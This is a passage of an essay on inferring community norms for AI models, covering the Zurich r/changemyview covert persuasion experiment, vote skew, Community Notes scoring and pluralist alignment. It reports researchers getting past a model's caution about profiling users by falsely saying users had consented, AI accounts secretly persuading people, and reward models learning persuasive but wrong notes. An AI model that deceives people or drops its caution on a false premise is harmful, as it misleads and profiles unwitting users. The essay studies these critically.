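That distinction is useful for anyone who trains a model on a group's records. A developer who tests such a model offline may still owe the group something. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes researchers who retracted a paper after complaints that it had distressed the community involved. But that community's members did not have to talk to anything the researchers built. When a model posts in a group, members spend time answering it, may change their minds because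 of it, and may trust each other less afterwards.

The Zurich researchers also used individual members' histories to argue with those same members. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that they told the model that profiled posters that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. No user had done so, and the researchers made the false statement to override any caution the model had about profiling strangers.

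Labelling the accounts as AI would have removed the deception but not the need for permission, because members may not want even a labelled bot in their community. PaperPing's bot was openly labelled, and a volunteer in each channel agreed to host it. It could read only the messages about papers. Labelling the r/changemyview accounts would also have made the deltas more useful to a developer, because they would have shown which arguments members accept from an AI.

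### How the university and Reddit responded

The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study. But the university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding. The moderators also complained that the researchers had moved towards personalised arguments without a further ethics review.

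The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. At first it declined to block publication, saying the risks were minimal and the findings important. The moderators feared that publication would encourage others to experiment on online communities without asking. Within days of the announcement, the researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers later apologised to the community and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

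Because the study was withdrawn, outsiders don't have the records for each condition that would help explain why the community-trained model did worse. The draft still circulates, and people continue to cite its success rates.

Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The results of those demands and of the university's wider investigation do not appear to be public as of December 2026.

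In May 2025, Reddit said it was stepping up efforts to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). Since 31 March 2026, it has also shown an "[App]" label on the profiles of registered automated accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). These measures would help against fully automated accounts but might not have stopped the Zurich team. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) explains that Reddit's check is meant to confirm that a person is behind an account, and researchers ran the Zurich accounts and reviewed every comment.

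## Whose norms a model should adopt

A model that learns norms from a chat record lets the few people who post and vote most represent the whole group, though nobody chose them to. Similarly, when the moderators of r/changemyview objected to the Zurich experiment, they spoke for almost four million users, most of whom had no say.

### Who leaves a trace

*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. This is a rough guess that doesn't come directly from the paper's data, and visitors without an account can't vote. But even if the true share were twenty times higher, the vote totals would still leave out 95% of visitors.

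Unequal activity can also make a minority's view look like the majority's. Suppose a forum's 1,000 members disagree about whether people should answer bad news with jokes. The 100 most active members mostly like the jokes and each cast 50 votes a month on them. The other 900 mostly dislike the jokes and each cast one vote a month.

| | Members who like the jokes | Members who dislike them | Votes for | Votes against |
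|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 active members | 80 | 20 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 900 other members | 270 | 630 | 270 | 630 |
| Whole forum | 350 | 650 | 4,270 | 1,630 |

Jokes get 72% of the votes, although 65% of members dislike them. A model trained on these votes would learn to joke. Collecting votes for another year wouldn't help, because the same 10% of members would still cast 85% of the votes.

Counting each member once would give the right answer here, but a developer would need to know who cast each vote, and Reddit shows only net scores. The method would also fail if most of the quieter members never voted. If only 90 of those 900 voted, and they split as before, 107 of the 190 voters would favour jokes even though most members don't.

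Members see these totals too. Someone who dislikes the jokes but always finds them at the top of the page may conclude that everyone else enjoys them, and say nothing. If people follow a norm because of what they think others expect, as Bicchieri argues, a small active group can sustain a norm that most members would happily drop. A bot that joins in with the jokes strengthens this false impression.

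### How early votes shape later ones

Even the people who vote don't judge independently. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), using a news site that works much like Reddit, according to MIT News. Over five months they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments. An artificial positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Users tended to correct artificial negative ratings.

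Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit and got different results. One random upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, but had no significant effect on the average score of comments. A downvote lowered posts' scores by 5% and comments' by 37%. Reddit ranks by score, whereas the earlier site ordered comments by time. A downvote on Reddit therefore also makes a comment harder to find, which may be why other users didn't vote it back up.

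The 37% figure calls for caution. The program assigned each comment to one of three groups with equal probability, but the groups contain 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments, and differences this large would almost never occur by chance. The paper's introduction also reports 128,316 comments, about 32,000 more than its results cover, so the experiment may have lost more comments from some groups than others. The groups of posts are almost equal in size, which makes the 11% figure easier to trust.

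One might hope that these distortions wash out as votes accumulate. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, show mathematically that they needn't. In their model, each person sees the current average $x$, has a private opinion $r$ between 0 and 1, and gives the rating $\lambda x+(1-\lambda)r$. Someone with $\lambda=0$ ignores the average, and someone with $\lambda=1$ copies it. If $\lambda$ doesn't depend on $x$, the average settles at

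$$R^*=\mu-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\lambda,r)}{1-\mathbb{E}[\lambda]}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average private opinion, $\mathbb{E}[\lambda]$ is the average susceptibility to influence, and $\operatorname{Cov}(\lambda,r)$ measures whether people who like the item are more or less easily influenced than those who don't. If opinion and susceptibility are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the errors cancel out.

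Suppose half of the raters love jokes ($r=1$) and ignore everyone else ($\lambda=0$), while the other half are lukewarm ($r=0.4$) and easily swayed ($\lambda=0.8$). The average private opinion is 0.7, but the covariance between $r$ and $\lambda$ is −0.12, and the average rating settles at 0.9 because the enthusiasts permanently pull up the lukewarm raters' ratings.

In some versions of the model, a few early raters decide where the average ends up. The paper proves that this can't happen if people defer less to an average the further it is from their own opinion. These results are theoretical, and nobody has measured these quantities in a chat group. But they give a reason not to assume that an average is accurate just because many people voted.

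### Following the local group

Suppose a developer could measure members' views accurately. The model could then do whatever the group it is addressing considers appropriate.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) points out that an assistant for comedy writers should behave differently from a customer-service representative. It holds that groups determine what is appropriate through conventions, which may cover two friends or most of the world. A follow-up, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), argues that a company that doesn't know whether its model is being used in a library or a casino has to make it behave suitably for the library, so the model is bland everywhere. The paper also argues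 that supposedly neutral principles carry the moral assumptions of the people who wrote them. If so, a model that refused to follow local norms would be following its developer's norms instead.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar position in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay but give institutions a larger role. Norms have gaps and people disagree about how they apply, so larger groups need a recognised body to say what counts as a breach. The essay calls such a body a classification institution. A court is one, and a forum's moderators could be another. The body has to be stable, clear and neutral, among other things, for members to keep backing its decisions. On this view, an agent should watch how people react and also be able to look up what the body has decided.

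A practical difficulty with following the group is that current models may follow the wrong things. Wynn and colleagues found that newcomers copied members' quirks along with the enforced rule. A better model might avoid this.

The moral difficulty would remain. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that much of what norms require is arbitrary, that entrenched power sustains some norms, and that some do material harm. Explaining why a norm exists in a group gives a newcomer no reason to support it. The 2025 paper rejects the charge of relativism and calls its approach pragmatism, because the approach aims to stop conflicts between groups from tearing a society apart. That reply is fair where groups clash, but it applies much less to a peaceful group that harms its own members.

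Norms also depend on roles. According to the 2026 paper, the same act can be appropriate for a judge but not for a litigant, and people often direct sanctions at a role rather than at an individual. A record of how members treat each other is therefore evidence of what members may do, but it may be weak evidence of what they will accept from a bot, as the r/changemyview experiment showed.

### Asking people directly

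When chat records are ambiguous, a developer could instead ask people what they want. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, describe the largest attempt to do this, a dataset called Community Alignment, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

The team first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. Three replies were hand-picked, two expressing opposite values and one balanced between them. The fourth came from an ordinary Llama model. Most requests varied along one of two dimensions from research on world values, either from traditional to secular values or from an emphasis on security ("survival") to an emphasis on self-expression.

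People in every country differed widely, but 21 language models did not. When the models answered in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the team calculates that they matched only 41% of people's preferences. This may overstate the mismatch, because the main analysis leaves out every case where someone chose the ordinary Llama reply. For people who usually chose that reply, the analysis therefore counts only their other choices.

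In any method that uses preference pairs, people can only choose among the replies they see. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and every candidate reply is secular, the choices can't reveal that a user would have preferred one about faith. When the researchers drew four replies from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. When they asked for four replies that represent diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. For survival values, it rose from 30% to 53%. Replies from one model prompted this way were better training data than ordinary samples from all 21 models.

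The team used this technique to collect 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the same five countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of replies, so researchers can study how people disagree instead of just averaging their judgments. In 44% of cases, the annotators also gave reasons for their choice, which votes don't include.

A group's archive, like a narrow set of candidates, can't show how members would react to kinds of replies it doesn't include. If nobody in a forum has ever answered bad news with a practical suggestion, the forum's votes can't show whether members would welcome one, but asking them could.

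Community Alignment doesn't describe the norms of communities that share a chat. Its balanced sample of French adults, for example, can't show whether a particular French gaming server tolerates swearing. The annotators also chose the replies they would like to receive themselves, and people may want something different from a bot that speaks in front of their friends. A forum could run its own small version of the survey with replies written for its own threads, but the members who volunteered to answer would mostly be the active ones. YouGov, the polling company that ran the original survey, solved this problem with recruitment that few forums can afford.

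### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Community Notes, which X launched in 2021, deals with skewed participation in another way. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and the system looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the scoring model:

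$$r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u\cdot f_n$$

- $r_{un}$ is the model's prediction of how user $u$ rates note $n$.
- $\mu$ reflects how generous raters are overall, and $i_u$ how generous this user is.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ represent the viewpoints of the user and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.
- $i_n$ is what remains, the note's appeal after the model has allowed for viewpoint. This is its helpfulness score.

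Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, with $\mu = 0.3$ and $i_u = 0$. Suppose also that 90 of 100 raters belong to one camp ($f_u=1$) and ten to the other ($f_u=-1$).

| | Rating from the 90 | Rating from the 10 | Plain average | $f_n$ | $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note both camps like | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 |

The partisan note scores higher on the average but clearly lower on $i_n$. In the forum with the 80 active joke-lovers, a score like $i_n$ would account for their enthusiasm coming from only one side.

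Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose letting language models write notes alongside people, while only people rate the notes and their ratings train the models. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft, calculate the $i_n$ those ratings would produce, and reward the writing model when it is high. They call this training reinforcement learning from community feedback. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on citation signals, but citations measure attention within a field and don't require opponents to agree.

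The proposal is appealing because neither camp can win just by turning out in greater numbers. It acknowledges that a model that maximises helpfulness ratings may learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, backed by convincing sources. The model may also settle on a single inoffensive style, so the proposal suggests giving extra reward for novelty.

Group norms pose a further problem because the method needs many ratings and a real disagreement to bridge. In a community where everyone praises fasting, a note praising fasting would win approval across whatever minor differences exist. Some good norms also never appeal to both sides, such as a rule protecting a minority whom the majority enjoys teasing.

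### Local norms within outside limits

Most people who favour local norms accept some limits. Leibo and colleagues (2025) propose that communities shape the models they use "while respecting broader societal constraints". The company that makes the underlying model would keep basic safety guardrails, and other developers would adapt the model to particular settings.

Societies already let groups enforce their own norms within limits. The Knight essay gives the example of religious groups in the United States, which may shun members for immodest dress but may not abuse children or break federal anti-discrimination law. Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 illustrates why a model needs similar limits.

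It is hard to decide who should set the limits. If supposedly neutral principles reflect the culture of the people who wrote them, as the 2025 paper argues, then so do a developer's guardrails, and the paper doesn't explain how to tell a guardrail from an imposition. The law shouldn't automatically set the limits either. Russian courts have imprisoned people for posts about the war in Ukraine, and a model that treated Russian law as its outer limit would help suppress such posts.

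The paper proposes spreading authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators, so that no single one decides everything. This makes abuse harder but leaves open who prevails when a platform permits what a regulator forbids. The Knight essay's requirements for classification institutions would help, because a limit is easier to defend if its author publishes it, applies it to every group alike and hears appeals. By that standard, an instruction hidden in a system prompt is a poor way to set a limit.

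### When the group's norms are harmful

Without outside limits, a model can adopt a group's harmful norms, as the models of eating-disorder communities show. Asking members which reply they prefer wouldn't necessarily help, since many would sincerely choose the one that praises dietary restraint. Someone outside the current membership therefore needs a say in which norms the model adopts.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) distinguishes a democratic approach, in which the people affected decide how an AI system should behave, from an epistocratic one, which defers to experts on ethics. In this case, the people affected include former members and perhaps members' families. Clinicians would be experts on what fasting does to the body rather than on ethics. There seems to be little reason to listen to only one of these groups.

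A limit also doesn't have to replace all of the forum's norms. A model could keep the forum's warmth, short messages and dislike of lectures, and still never offer a fasting tip. That would probably reach members better than a leaflet in clinical language. However, manner and content can't always be separated. Tessa's "awesome" was only a matter of tone, but it did harm because of the message Tessa was answering.

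### When the group is divided

*Positive Alignment* (2026) summarises proposals by Sorensen and colleagues for representing people who disagree. Under Overton pluralism, a model gives the whole range of defensible answers to a disputed question. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as the population does. Either approach could use a set of small models, each trained on one community and connected to a general model, so that a developer can add a community without retraining the rest.

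These ideas work better for answering questions about norms than for deciding how to act. A model can describe both views when someone asks whether jokes about bad news are acceptable, but when someone has just failed an exam, it has to either joke or not. A model that matched the forum's 65–35 split would joke in 35 cases out of 100, and most members would think it behaved badly in those cases.

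How strongly each side feels is often more useful to know than how many people are on it. If a joke in reply to bad news hurts the people who dislike it, and those who like it would hardly miss it, condolences are the better choice even if most people prefer the joke. Votes don't record this difference because mild and strong preferences count equally. The bot could also ask the person with the bad news, or match that person's tone.

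*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) warns that a model can offer several answers and still be limited to categories that someone else chose. It recommends recording disagreement, explaining how the developer combined people's views, and setting conditions that trigger a revision. For the forum, that would mean storing "65% against, mostly quieter members" instead of the rule "no jokes", and reviewing that entry when complaints arrive.

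The Knight essay also proposes that agents help enforce norms, for example by refusing to deal with firms that flout the law. It argues that people will have less reason to behave well if they increasingly deal with agents that don't care whether they do. That is plausible for settled laws. But in a forum divided over jokes, an agent that ignored or rebuked everyone who made one would be taking a side, and it could do so in every thread at any hour. It seems wiser for an agent not to enforce a norm until the group, or whoever decides for it, has settled the matter.

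### When one person belongs to several groups

Most people belong to many groups at once. Leibo and colleagues (2026) suggest that a person finds the right behaviour by asking what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in it. Someone who is a parent, a nurse and a member of a gaming server answers these questions differently over the course of a day.

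An assistant that writes for this person can usually follow the norms of whichever group will read the message. It is harder to decide what information from one group the assistant should use in another. Suppose the nurse has told a peer-support forum about burnout, and later asks the assistant to draft a message to the ward's channel explaining a missed meeting. Mentioning the burnout would be a serious mistake, even if it is the real reason.

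The 2025 paper argues that models should have much more information about their surroundings, and acknowledges that this creates a privacy problem. It adopts the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately for its context. On this view, the norms of the forum where the nurse confided would still apply to the confession after it leaves the forum. That is a reasonable rule, but an assistant with one shared memory can't apply it unless it also stores where each fact came from.

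Sometimes the groups' norms conflict. The ward may expect staff to keep mistakes private, while the nursing profession expects staff to report them. Counting messages doesn't help resolve this, because the ward's channel will contain much more text than any professional code. The nurse has to decide, and the assistant can at most point out the conflict.

### From accepted to acceptable

A message that stays up is only weak evidence that members approved of it, since they may have missed it or been afraid to object. According to the 2025 paper, a society can be stable because people submit to coercion, serve their own interests or act out of habit, and many of them may only act as if they agree. Any of these could produce a chat history with little open conflict.

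Better data could help distinguish what members approve of from what they merely let pass, but no amount of data can establish that what they approve of is right. The Knight essay draws on Adam Smith's distinction between avoiding blame and avoiding blameworthiness. Smith's moral person avoids conduct that deserves blame even if nobody would ever give it. A model that predicts sanctions perfectly has learned only to avoid blame, so if a group never objects to mockery of newcomers, the model will mock them too.

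*Positive Alignment* makes the related point that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a developer should treat preferences as data and not as the target. Gerard and Volkova similarly call their density scores descriptive. The danger comes later, when DPO turns a description of what members usually write into a target for the model.

A group's explicit endorsement of a norm would add a good deal. Suppose the bot's developer shows the forum a proposed norm, "The bot will answer bad news with sympathy and won't joke", and members discuss it and vote. They would be judging the bot's conduct rather than each other's, so the difference between the roles would no longer matter. Each member's view would count once. The losing side would know what the group had decided and whom to ask for a change. The developer would also learn at once if the inferred norm was wrong, which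 is better than finding out from the bot's mistakes.

Endorsement still has limits. Turnout may be poor, and the people who vote may again be the most active. A vote also doesn't represent people outside the group, and a forum's unanimous vote for fasting tips would not make them safe. But unlike old messages, a vote does show that the group has accepted this behaviour from this bot.

### When agents' messages become evidence

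Once a bot posts in a group, its messages become part of the chat history that it or the next bot learns from. Suppose 60% of a forum's replies to bad news are sympathetic and the rest are jokes. A bot trained on the forum always chooses the more typical reply, so it is sympathetic every time. If it writes 30% of all replies, the sympathetic share of the history rises to 72%, although no member has changed their mind.

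If members go on as before, the share stays at 72%. But if they adapt to what they read, the next round starts from 72%, and the share rises to about 80%, then 86%, and approaches 100%. A later analyst would find a strong local norm of sympathy, much of which the bot had created.

Some evidence suggests that people adapt in this way. Leibo and colleagues' 2026 paper cites experiments by Centola and others in 2018, in which a minority that stuck to its own convention won over the whole group once it reached a critical size of about 25%. A bot resembles such a minority because it is very good at sticking to a convention. The comparison is loose, though, because the threshold is a share of members, not messages, and one bot that posts often may not persuade people as a quarter of their friends would. Several bots built on the same model might come closer.

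The simplest precaution is to label agents' messages and exclude them when inferring norms. Members' reactions to those messages are worth keeping because they are the only direct evidence of what the group accepts from an agent. But filtering can't remove an agent's influence on what people write themselves. To infer norms without that influence, a developer would need messages from before the agent arrived or from a few threads where it never posts. The older messages become outdated as norms change for unrelated reasons, so the threads without the agent are the better comparison.

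Li and colleagues propose pooling notes written by people and by language models and having only people rate them, so that models don't grade their own work. They worry that people may stop writing notes when models produce them faster, and that raters may be unable to keep up. Raters also learn what a good note looks like from the notes they read. If models write most of those notes, raters may gradually adopt the models' standards, even though people still do all the rating.
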